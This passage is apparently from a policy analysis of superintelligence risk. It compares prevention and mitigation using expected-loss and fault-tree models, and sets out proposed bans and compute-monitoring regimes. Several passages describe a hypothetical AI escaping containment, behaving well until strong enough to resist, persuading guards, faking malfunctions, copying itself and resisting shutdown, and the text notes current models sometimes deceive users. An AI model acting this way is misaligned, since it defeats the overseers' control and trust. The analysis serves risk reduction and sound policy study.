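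This extreme result depends on insurance so complete that the islanders no longer mind a flood, and nobody can prepare that well for superintelligence. But the administrative problem still arises if one ministry regulates AI companies and another pays for hospitals' backup systems. Someone above both has to compare what each would achieve with an extra dollar.

Preventing superintelligence and limiting its harm can compete for the same money, but prevention helps with limiting harm when it delays superintelligence. A two-year delay gives hospitals two more years to install and test their backups. Some measures serve both purposes. A government that knows where the largest computing clusters are can check whether anyone is breaking a restriction and can identify which machines to switch off in an emergency.

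### Three layers of defence

The model's single *q* is too coarse for deciding what to fund, because a shutdown drill and an underground shelter both count as mitigation but do very different things. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides the defences against extinction into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets enough people survive a global catastrophe to recover from it. Resilience in this sense matters only after a catastrophe has become global, so keeping hospitals and power stations working during an emergency would mostly count as response.

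If *c* is the probability that a catastrophe starts, *g* the probability that it then becomes global, and *e* the probability that a global catastrophe then causes extinction, the probability of extinction is

*c* × *g* × *e*.

Suppose that *c* is 0.5, *g* is 0.8 and *e* is 0.1, so that the probability of extinction is 0.04. Lowering *c* by 0.1 reduces that probability to 0.032. Lowering *e* by only 0.05 halves *e*, which reduces the probability to 0.02. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors therefore advise planners to ask which factor they can halve the most times, and to ignore the size of the change in percentage points.

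A factor close to 1 is often very hard to halve. A large asteroid that has struck will almost certainly cause a global catastrophe, so they would spend the money on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies, and little on stopping the damage from spreading.

They apply the scheme to an AI system that learns unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals. They expected such a system to get past the first layer because nobody had foreseen the danger. That was reasonable in 2020, but many researchers have since described the danger, so it now fits better in their category of accidents. For accidents, they recommend fail-safe designs, strict operating routines and, in some cases, giving up the technology. At the second layer, the damage could grow enormously in a single step. Responders would have few chances to intervene, but blocking that step would achieve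 a great deal. At the third layer, the system would be trying to reach everyone and could anticipate their survival plans, so a remote shelter that would protect people from a pandemic might not protect them from a system searching for it.

For this scenario *e* may well be close to 1, and money for shelters would do more good if spent on the other two layers. In general, though, the authors expect a large budget to do best when divided among all three, because the first improvements to any layer tend to be the cheapest. A small budget may run out before it is worth moving to a second layer. They acknowledge that their analysis leaves out how one layer affects another. For example, travel restrictions during a pandemic might delay research on a treatment.

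The best division also changes over time. Once an uncontrolled system exists, prevention has failed and it is too late to start building the other two layers, so work on mitigation that takes a long time to prepare has to begin while prevention still seems likely to succeed.

### A fault tree of the routes to catastrophe

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, break the sequence into smaller steps using a fault tree, a diagram that engineers also use to study nuclear power plant accidents. It starts with the unwanted outcome and works back to its causes, joining them with AND where all must occur and with OR where any one is enough. The outcome here is that a superintelligence gains a decisive advantage over humanity and uses it to cause a global catastrophe, which can happen only if six conditions all hold. Barrett and Baum consider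 five interventions: review boards, safety research, human enhancement, confinement, and enforcement by other AI systems.

| Condition | Where the interventions act |
|---|---|
| An AI that improves itself can become superintelligent | None |
| Someone builds such an AI | Review boards stop risky projects or cut off their funding |
| Containment fails | Review boards require containment; confinement restricts the system's hardware or software; other AI systems hold it back; people with enhanced abilities keep up with a slow takeoff |
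| People fail to give it safe goals | Safety research, before and during takeoff |
| It does not adopt safe goals by itself | None |
| Nobody deters it | None |

The first two conditions and the failure of any limits on takeoff determine whether superintelligence arrives, so they make up *p*. The remaining conditions make up *q*.

None of the five interventions is reliable. A national review board has no power over foreign projects and may not know about secret ones. The technology for enhancing people may not exist in time, and enhanced researchers could build a dangerous system sooner. AI enforcers work only if they are willing and able to do the job, and Bengio's defensive AI faces the same difficulty. Barrett and Baum cite Bostrom's view that nobody could deter a superintelligence that had a decisive advantage.

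Because all six conditions must hold, breaking any one of them is enough to prevent this kind of catastrophe. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity might survive. In two, AI never becomes dangerously powerful, either because the science proves too hard or because people forbid the research. In the other two, powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy humanity, or people can oversee it.

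A long list of conditions can make a catastrophe look less likely than it is. Multiplying the probabilities of the six conditions gives 1.6% if each is 0.5, but 53% if each is 0.9. This calculation also assumes that the conditions are independent, but a system clever enough to escape containment would probably be harder to deter too. Each probability should therefore assume that the earlier conditions already hold. Barrett and Baum did not put numbers on the tree because they thought the values were too uncertain.

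They were also unsure of the tree's structure. They listed four kinds of measure that developers might build into an AI before takeoff: safe goals, goals that stay stable as the system changes, openness to correction, and a catch-all for anything else. Nobody knows whether one of these would be enough or whether developers need them all. If each has an even chance of failing, independently of the others, the overall chance of failure is 1 in 16 when one success is enough and 15 in 16 when all four must succeed. Research that settled this could change a planner's estimate of *q* more than a modest improvement in any one measure would.

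The tree leaves out the case in which a superintelligence obeys a small group that uses it to seize power. It also assumes that losing control of humanity's future is not a catastrophe in itself, though Barrett and Baum acknowledge that people may dispute this. A government that rejects the assumption should set *q* higher and put more effort into the first two conditions and containment.

### Measures that help with one problem and worsen another

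Many real measures change more than one factor, unlike those considered so far. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) told a United States Senate subcommittee about five dangers from AGI. It might give one country a decisive new weapon, shift the balance of power more gradually, help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, act as an independent agent, or make the world less stable as countries compete for it. He asked the senators to imagine a company announcing a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of human programmers. Such an announcement could raise several of the five problems at once.

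In his interview with RAND, Mitre advised governments not to "over-optimize for any one" of the security problems AGI poses. A crash programme to build AGI makes sense for a government that cares only about keeping its lead, but it might push China into a race. A moratorium until developers can show that they can control their systems addresses the danger of an escaped AI, but he thought another country might move ahead in the meantime and turn the technology into a weapon.

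The expected-loss model can be used to check such a measure. Suppose that a moratorium halves *p* from 0.5 to 0.25, but the remaining projects are in places with weaker safeguards, so *q* rises from 0.2. The joint risk falls only if *q* stays below 0.4. If *q* reached 0.5, the joint risk would rise from 0.10 to 0.125. A moratorium that covered every capable country would not have this problem. The same check applies to the crash programme, whose supporters need to show that a more careful winner would lower *q* by a larger factor than the race raised *p*.

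Mitre advised, at a minimum, avoiding surprise by finding out what the technology can do and letting government staff, such as cyber operators, experiment with the leading models. Knowing more helps with all five problems, so it is sensible to spend money on this early, though it doesn't settle what to do when two of the problems conflict.

### If the outcome is extinction

Krueger (2026), a professor and AI safety researcher, argues that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct." He thinks that extinction from AI could be more likely than not, and that only an international ban on developing more powerful systems would reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

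The strength of his objection depends on how bad a planner considers extinction. Suppose the *q* of 0.2 consists of a 5% chance of extinction and a 15% chance of a lesser catastrophe, and the planner counts extinction as 100 times as bad. If superintelligence arrives, extinction then contributes 0.05 × 100 = 5 units of expected loss, and the lesser catastrophe contributes 0.15. Eliminating the lesser catastrophe would reduce expected loss only as much as cutting the risk of extinction by 3%, from 5% to 4.85%. On these figures, Krueger is right that preventing extinction should come first.

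He goes too far in calling everything else meaningless. In this example, a catastrophe that people survive is three times as likely as extinction, and working hospitals could save many lives in it. The two aims also need different resources. A treaty needs diplomats, political agreement and inspectors, and cancelling an order for hospital generators would hardly make a treaty more likely. His ordering should apply where both aims need the same people's time, such as that of the few officials who understand both AI and national security.

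Some mitigation also reduces the chance of extinction. One example is isolating a system before it spreads, which belongs to the response layer. Whether such isolation is possible is a separate dispute.

### Whether anything works after arrival

People who doubt that AI could destroy humanity often argue that there would be chances to stop it. Swoboda and colleagues collected these arguments and identified five checkpoints. People can decline to build a superintelligence, as the psychologist Steven Pinker argues. They can also keep control of the electricity and computer chips it needs, avoid automating the whole economy, keep it away from weapons, and switch it off if it becomes threatening.

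Swoboda and colleagues find the last four checkpoints unconvincing, because a superintelligence would by definition be better than people at planning and persuasion. It could earn money on financial markets, break into weapons systems, and keep copies of itself in many places. It could also make itself so important to power grids and payment systems that switching it off would do great damage. They think the first checkpoint is more promising, but only if people can recognise a dangerous system before finishing it and can agree not to build it. They note that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause an open letter called for in 2023.

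This is a good reason to put prevention first, but a response might still work, because the first uncontrolled system may be much weaker than a full superintelligence. Suppose 40% of potential catastrophes would begin with a system that people could still stop, and a rehearsed shutdown would work in half of those cases and none of the others. The shutdown would then prevent 20% of catastrophes and lower *q* from 0.2 to 0.16, the same cut as in the first table.

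The 40% figure is invented, and it could be far too high. A system that understood its position might behave well until it was powerful enough to resist, so few early failures would appear. A fast takeoff would have a similar effect. Barrett and Baum also mention that a system might persuade its guards to release it, or pretend to malfunction so that they temporarily lift the restrictions.

The checkpoints look stronger if a superintelligence obeys its operators. Courts, legislatures and staff who refuse orders can still restrain the company or government that operates it, at least until the operators have used it to get around these checks.

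### Whether preparation weakens prevention

A government that has bought backup systems and held drills may decide that it is safe to let development continue. AI companies could use the preparations as an argument against regulation. Insured homeowners similarly take less care with their wiring when insurers can't observe it. Ihori and McGuire believe that governments in general pay too little attention to lowering the odds of disaster.

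Their work is theoretical, however, and doesn't measure how officials respond to AI preparations. Complacency would also have to raise *p* by a fairly large amount to cancel the benefit of mitigation. If mitigation cuts *q* from 0.2 to 0.16, *p* would have to rise from 0.5 to 0.625 before the joint risk returned to 0.10. A smaller programme that cut *q* only to 0.19 would lose its benefit once *p* passed about 0.53, so preparations that reassure people without reducing *q* much are the most likely to raise the joint risk.

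The government can keep the effect small by making one office responsible for the whole risk, so that money saved by prevention counts in that office's favour. Whenever the government announces a preparation, it can also publish an estimate of the harm that would remain. A badly failed drill might even persuade ministers that they can't rely on the response and need to do more to prevent an emergency, although nobody has tested this for superintelligence.

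### Safety measures that postpone failure

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne make a more surprising objection in *AI Safety*. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would let her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so giving it to her would lead to a fatal accident instead of a few broken bones.

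The argument about AI has four premises. A serious safety failure, such as one that kills at least 10,000 people, will certainly happen. The more powerful AI is at its first such failure, the worse people should expect the outcome to be. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful. And people shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse. It follows that they shouldn't adopt the safety measures.

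To see how much the first premise matters, suppose that without a certain measure AI fails early and kills 20,000 people, while with it AI fails later and kills 2 million. If failure is certain, the measure raises the death toll a hundredfold. If the measure also has some chance of preventing failure permanently, it lowers the expected number of deaths only when that chance is above 99%. Cappelen and his co-authors doubt that safety can ever become that reliable, because it depends on fallible people and devices and because preventing all harm takes far more precision than causing it. Even if AI's contribution to safety grows as fast as the danger it poses, a brief lapse could be disastrous.

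They are also sceptical about limiting the damage after a failure. Mitigation might postpone failures, as safety measures do, or make their timing less predictable. Suppose that damage grows with the square of the number of years before failure. A failure that is certain to happen in year five causes 25 units of damage. If failure is equally likely in year one or year nine, the average date is still year five, but expected damage rises to (1 + 81) ÷ 2 = 41 units.

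The argument's weak point is its assumption that the climb continues. In a reply posted with *AI Safety* on the forum LessWrong, someone who had only skimmed the paper objected that the main safety measure under discussion is to pause or halt development. A halt wouldn't help anyone climb higher. Cappelen and his co-authors allow that people might choose not to build such powerful systems, and they list a ban on some kinds of AI research among the policies their argument could support.

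They also accept some ordinary mitigation, such as developing an antiviral in advance against a virus that people expect AI to release, as long as it doesn't speed up the development of more powerful systems. A measure can also both lower the probability and limit the harm, just as handles fixed to the rock make a climber less likely to fall and give the climber something to grab during a fall.

Their argument is therefore most useful for testing individual measures. A planner should ask whether each one would lead developers to run more powerful systems than they would otherwise dare to. A safety certificate that permits a company to train a much larger model could easily have this effect, and its benefits would have to outweigh the greater damage from a later failure. Backup power for a hospital is unlikely to change what any AI company decides to build.

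## What a ban on superintelligence would prohibit and how it would be enforced

No country has banned superintelligence, but campaigners, researchers and legislators have drafted bans in enough detail for a planner to compare them. Some drafts define a forbidden system by the number of operations used to train it, which inspectors can check before the system is finished. Others define it by what it could do, which is closer to the danger but hard to establish before someone has built the system.

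### The Statement on Superintelligence

The shortest proposal is the Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Tens of thousands of people signed it. Miotti notes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the signatories included Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice.

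The letter does not define either condition. The median answer in AI Impacts' survey of researchers gave a 10% chance of extinction or a similar disaster, so those researchers are clearly far from such a consensus. Because the prohibition would stop anyone from building a superintelligence to test, scientists would have to reach consensus through theory and experiments with weaker systems. Public support is easier to measure, but an opinion poll and a vote in parliament could give different results, and the letter does not specify which countries' publics have to agree. A statute would need to name the scientists, the majority required among them, and the body that decides on the public's behalf.

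### A draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out how such a ban could work. It was written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for its warnings about superintelligence. They want to stop development before anyone builds an AGI that can automate AI research, because such a system might produce superintelligence within months or a few years.

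The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, which could later admit other states with influence over AI development. A technical body would coordinate the inspections. Both countries have to take part because, by the proposal's estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months if the United States halted alone. If both halted but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up.

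The agreement would set two limits on new training:

| Operations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> | No approval or monitoring |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Developers need approval, and inspectors monitor the run |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Forbidden |

By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable value inside the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) in its training text. A model with 70 billion parameters could therefore train on about 2.4 trillion tokens before reaching the upper limit, since 6 × 70 billion × 2.4 trillion ≈ 10<sup>24</sup>.

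Developers have already trained models above that limit. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Under the ban, people could keep using both, but nobody could train a new model on that scale. Scher and his co-authors chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, and a limit that is too high could be disastrous.

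### Finding and monitoring the chips

Inspectors can check these limits because training the most advanced AI takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. The agreement would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or other chips of equal total computing power, outside a monitored facility. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025.

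To see what this rule achieves, suppose that each H100 performs 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, about half its advertised maximum. Sixteen of them would reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations in about two weeks but would need four years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. A thousand would reach 10<sup>24</sup> in 23 days. The owner of a small cluster could therefore evade the approval rule, but would need years to break the prohibition.

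Governments would first have to find the chips that companies already own. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would combine sales records, compulsory reports from owners, electricity use and tips from whistleblowers, and inspectors could demand entry to suspicious sites. The danger depends on how many chips remain hidden, whatever their share of the world's stock, so tracking only new chips as they leave the factory would not be enough, although it would be easier and new chips will soon outnumber old ones. Ten thousand hidden H100s could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a little over two days. Scher and colleagues also reject voluntary registration, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

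Inspectors at a monitored facility then have to determine whether the chips are running finished models, which would remain legal, or training new ones. Training usually keeps thousands of chips exchanging data on one job for weeks, whereas users' requests are many small jobs. This difference is becoming less reliable as a sign because developers now do part of their training by having a model produce and score huge numbers of practice answers, which can look much like ordinary use. The MIRI researchers expect inspectors to need continuous physical access at first. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could later reduce the number of visits and allow more legitimate use, but engineers still have to develop them.

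The inspectors' records would have to be nearly complete. At the rate assumed above, a facility with 10,000 H100s performs about 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations a year. If inspectors could not account for 5% of those operations, the unexplained 7.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> would be enough for seven forbidden training runs. To rule out even one, they would have to account for about 99.4% of the operations.

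### Restrictions on research

The training limits would gradually lose their effect if researchers kept finding ways to build the same system with fewer operations. The MIRI draft relies on an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would achieve in three years what takes 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> today. After five years, governments would have to lower the limit by a factor of 243 to keep the same protection, and eventually home computers might be powerful enough to be dangerous. A single discovery can also cause a large drop. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the number of operations needed by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

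The agreement would prohibit research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or undermine the inspections. It would explicitly allow narrow applications such as self-driving cars. The restrictions could extend to methods unlike today's neural networks if those methods began to look capable of producing superintelligence.

Research is harder to monitor than chips, but by one estimate only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would interview these people, gather intelligence and set up programmes for whistleblowers. Inspectors would check that approved training runs used only permitted methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would suggest forbidden research. A researcher could still develop an idea on paper and test it on 16 chips without leaving much trace, so monitoring research is probably the weakest part of the verification.

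### Violators and the end of the agreement

Countries outside the agreement would face export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. If members learned that a government or company was working towards superintelligence, they would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could then disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues compare this disruption to past interventions against breaches of arms-control agreements. Such interventions against nuclear programmes have included sabotage and air strikes. A government should decide before signing how far it would go.

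The agreement has no fixed end date and might last for decades. Its possible conditions for lifting the restrictions are more specific than the Statement's and include an alignment field with several years of success, a consensus that its methods work for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored project to continue development. Leaders might add conditions on unemployment and the concentration of power. Because the authors saw no political will for the full agreement in 2025, they suggest building up to it in stages, starting with transparency measures.

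Part of the draft may already need revision. It concentrates on training, but warns that once an AI can automate much of AI research, governments will also have to control how people run it, which requires more intrusive inspections. METR's November 2026 assessment attributed most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI's help with research, so anyone adapting the draft should prepare those extra controls now.

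### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it defines superintelligence as a system that outperforms people in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

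The sponsors appear to have narrowed the first part of the definition before introducing the bill. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and any system that someone could easily modify to do so. That wording would also have banned AGI. The later wording leaves AGI legal until it outperforms people, although a court might have to decide whether "people" means the average worker or the best expert.

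The bill also covers "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives as examples a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify its own functions. Accounts differ on how the bill would treat a system with one of these abilities. Roll Call describes a ban on such systems, but Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign, and according to the sponsors' summary, a new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. The difference matters because current models sometimes deceive their users, so a strict ban could cover products already on sale.

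Alongside the permanent ban, the bill would temporarily pause advanced AI, which its section-by-section summary defines as systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations or more. Ten thousand H100s could perform that many in about 23 days. The threshold is ten times the MIRI draft's upper limit. It is also fixed, so if better methods keep cutting the operations needed by two-thirds each year, a system that takes 10<sup>25</sup> today would take about 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> in two years and escape the pause.

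The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Officials could meet these conditions without any evidence that advanced AI had become safer. A president who disliked the pause could end it by filling the posts quickly and issuing weak rules, while a Congress that favoured it could prolong it by refusing to fund the department.

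After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit a plan before starting development and get approval before releasing the system. The department would monitor advanced systems throughout their life cycle, with advice from a board of experts. The department could also order a company to disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

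Filings and inspections work best with developers who declare what they are doing, so the bill relies on severe penalties to deter the rest. Company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended to build a superintelligence. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit assets and intellectual property. The sponsors' summary also includes a "corporate death penalty", which would force a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

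The bill would have the new department work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. The sponsors also propose export controls to stop others from building it.

Congress has not passed the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported in September that it faced long odds under Republican control. In the November elections, voters approved 46 of 47 measures restricting data centre development, according to Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. That suggests public unease about AI, though people often oppose data centres for local reasons unrelated to superintelligence. Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech on 2 December. IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* reports that he plans to reintroduce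 the bill in January, when the text could change again. Unpassed bills lapse when a new Congress begins, so he must reintroduce it to keep it alive.

### The British bill

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in the United Kingdom on 8 September 2026. ControlAI, Miotti's campaigning non-profit, drafted the bill. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the bill's definition, which covers an AI system that can cause "serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can neutralise, circumvent or otherwise defeat the authorities.

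This definition avoids the problem of measuring intelligence. A hacking system might qualify if it could disable the police and the armed forces, even if it could do nothing else. A system that surpassed every scientist might not qualify until someone showed it could defeat the authorities, and by then it could be too late to enforce the law.

The bill would therefore also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", meaning the resources and inputs that could help someone build a superintelligence. The American bill uses the same word for dangerous abilities. The British approach could allow the authorities to act before a dangerous system exists, if they monitor the right inputs. The British bill would also require the United Kingdom to lead efforts towards an international ban.

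Sobel's proposal is a private member's bill, introduced by an individual MP without the government's backing. Such bills rarely become law. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Parliament scheduled the second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principles, for 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* said the bill was unlikely to progress much further.

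ControlAI has also given American congressional offices its own draft. Miotti writes that the draft would prohibit superintelligence but let other AI development continue, so it would not include the Sanders bill's general pause.

### Caps on training and running AI

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposed capping training at 10<sup>27</sup> operations, a thousand times the MIRI draft's upper limit. He also proposed that no one may run a system faster than 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, a speed that about 200,000 H100s would reach at the rate assumed above. Unlike a training limit alone, a speed limit restricts how quickly a finished system can work, or how many copies of it can work together.

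Aguirre is most concerned about systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Besides the caps, he wants their developers to face strict legal liability for harm, so that companies have a financial reason to build narrower or less autonomous tools. Governments would require developers to report large computations, and security features in the chips would help enforce the limits. His caps would leave far more room for new models than the MIRI draft, but would give less protection if a dangerous system turned out to need fewer operations than he expected.

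The table sets the five proposals side by side.

| Proposal | What it forbids | Who enforces it | How breaches come to light | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | Left open | Left open | When there is scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public support |
| MIRI draft treaty | Training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations; research towards superintelligence; more than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities | Member states, led by the United States and China | Chip tracking, inspections, intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers | No fixed date; possible conditions include proven alignment methods |
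| American bill | Superintelligence, permanently; advanced AI development, temporarily | A new federal department and the courts | Company filings, monitoring and inspection | Ban: only if Congress repeals it. Pause: when the department is staffed and has set rules |
| British bill | Developing, deploying or operating AI that could defeat the authorities | The British government | Monitoring of resources and inputs | No fixed date |
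| *Keep the Future Human* | Training above 10<sup>27</sup> operations; running AI above 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second | National governments, then an international agreement | Reports of large computations and security features in chips | No fixed date |

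## Whether a plan can rely on a ban: the arguments against and the replies

Critics of a ban on superintelligence argue that governments should not seek one because it would do more harm than good. They also argue that a ban might fail, so a contingency plan must also cover its failure. These two claims are easy to confuse, but a ban that might fail can still be worth seeking. Most of the usual objections are good reasons to prepare for a failed ban, but only a few are reasons not to try for one.

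### States that do not join

A ban that binds only some countries leaves the work to the others, which may be less careful. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists this among more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. An American halt would also use up the country's lead, which the MIRI researchers put at about six months, although the lead could last longer than that. In an example in *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Gan (2026), a follower six months behind needs a full year to catch a leader that has stopped. The follower at first gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas, and it slows down as the gap closes because it has fewer of them left to copy.

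Even rules that slow a country without stopping it can backfire. In the same example, a monthly limit on risk lowers the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the worldwide chance, because the follower catches up late, when both have very capable systems.

Supporters of a ban mostly agree that one country can't make it work alone. They rely on the United States and China joining together and then controlling who gets chips. Miotti points out in the magazine Persuasion that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, that one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines TSMC needs, and that Nvidia designs most of the leading chips. A country that refused to join would have trouble buying enough chips to build superintelligence.

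A country that refuses to join a ban might already own AI chips. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) thinks that diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force could deal with a few such countries, unless they held large numbers of untracked chips. Barnett, who also co-wrote the MIRI draft treaty, warns that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing quickly and that governments expecting a ban may stockpile them.

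It is also uncertain whether the United States and China would join a ban. In Gan's model, both gain if both stop, because each faces less risk of catastrophe and neither falls behind the other. But if each expects the other to race, neither has a reason to stop first. A war between them would make negotiation almost impossible.

This objection is strong against a national ban as a complete solution but weaker against a joint ban, where it mainly shows that members need a plan for countries that haven't joined.

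### Secret projects

Members may also cheat. The worst precedent is the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 and had no inspections. The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that sponsored it, but then expanded its own weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The West learned the programme's true scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989.

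Miotti argues that AI is easier to monitor, because the largest data centres use as much power as a small city and are visible in satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists used free images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates. But a violator may not need a site that big. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, so even if cooling and other equipment double that, the 10,000 chips that could reach the American bill's threshold in 23 days would need only 14 megawatts. Many factories use as much, and a government could put the chips inside a military base.

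Inspectors would therefore need access to military sites. Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other conduct intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. This precedent is encouraging, though missiles are much easier to count than computer programs.

A secret project also needs people who can keep quiet. If 300 people work on it and each has a 1% chance a year of revealing it, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 95%. Barnett adds that few researchers can advance the leading systems, so other people would probably notice if they disappeared into a government programme. But the Soviet case suggests that 1% may be much too high, since that programme employed tens of thousands of people. Leaks would be even less likely if AI systems did most of the research.

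Members that discover a violation still need time to respond, and Gan calculates how much they would have. In the example, two countries stop work but the supply of AI chips keeps doubling every six months. If the follower secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's level. If it resumed two years later, it would need only 5.74 months, because it would have far more chips. The less time there is to respond, the more monitoring both countries need to deter cheating. Once the response time falls below 6.89 months, which happens in month 18.9, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them.

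Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it would rule the agreement out from the start. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, longer than any of these periods. The dates depend on assumed values for what each country stands to gain, so they are not forecasts, but the mechanism is plausible.

In Gan's model, the time to respond shrinks because chips accumulate, so it would stay constant if no new chips were made. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes a worldwide moratorium on making them. Such a moratorium would be expensive for chipmakers and their customers, and it would make the ban harder to negotiate.

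### Definitions that come too late or catch too much

A ban that depends on what a system can do may take effect too late. Barnett warns that nobody knows before training a system what abilities it will have, and that governments may recognise a point of no return only after passing it. Stopping a finished system is much harder than stopping its training, because a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. The parameters of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, so they fit on a portable drive. A company that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to a rival government that it had kept no copy.

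Drafters can make a ban apply earlier by defining danger more broadly, but it will then cover harmless systems too. Barnett counts a system as "catastrophically dangerous" if someone could modify it to give substantial help in building a harmful one. A strict regulator might apply that definition to coding assistants already on sale. Bostrom doubts that officials could write safety standards for AGI precisely enough to replace an outright ban.

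The Chemical Weapons Convention handles a similar difficulty by using two definitions. It forbids any toxic chemical intended for a weapon, so chlorine is legal for treating water but not for filling a bomb, and it also lists particular chemicals for inspectors to watch. An AI ban could likewise combine a broad prohibition with a compute limit that inspectors can check. The comparison is imperfect because filling a bomb with chlorine takes equipment that inspectors can look for, while a user can change what a general AI system does by typing a new instruction.

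A compute limit will still forbid some harmless models, and that is a real loss. But a company can recover from losing a harmless product, while it may be impossible to recall a dangerous model once copies exist. The problem of definition is a reason to draft a ban carefully and set its limits low, but not a reason for governments to do without one.

### How compute limits erode

Better algorithms weaken any fixed limit on training compute. The MIRI draft assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a training run at the American bill's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations could, after five years, match a system that originally needed about 2.4 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations (3<sup>5</sup> = 243 times as many).

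Nobody knows the rate precisely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of twofold to sixfold a year, and Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models of similar ability and found twofold to 400-fold reductions a year, with a median of about tenfold, but it had few data points and describes the method as quite unreliable. The table shows how much the choice of rate matters.

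| Yearly fall in operations needed | What a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations matches after five years | Limit that would then give the original protection |
|---|---|---|
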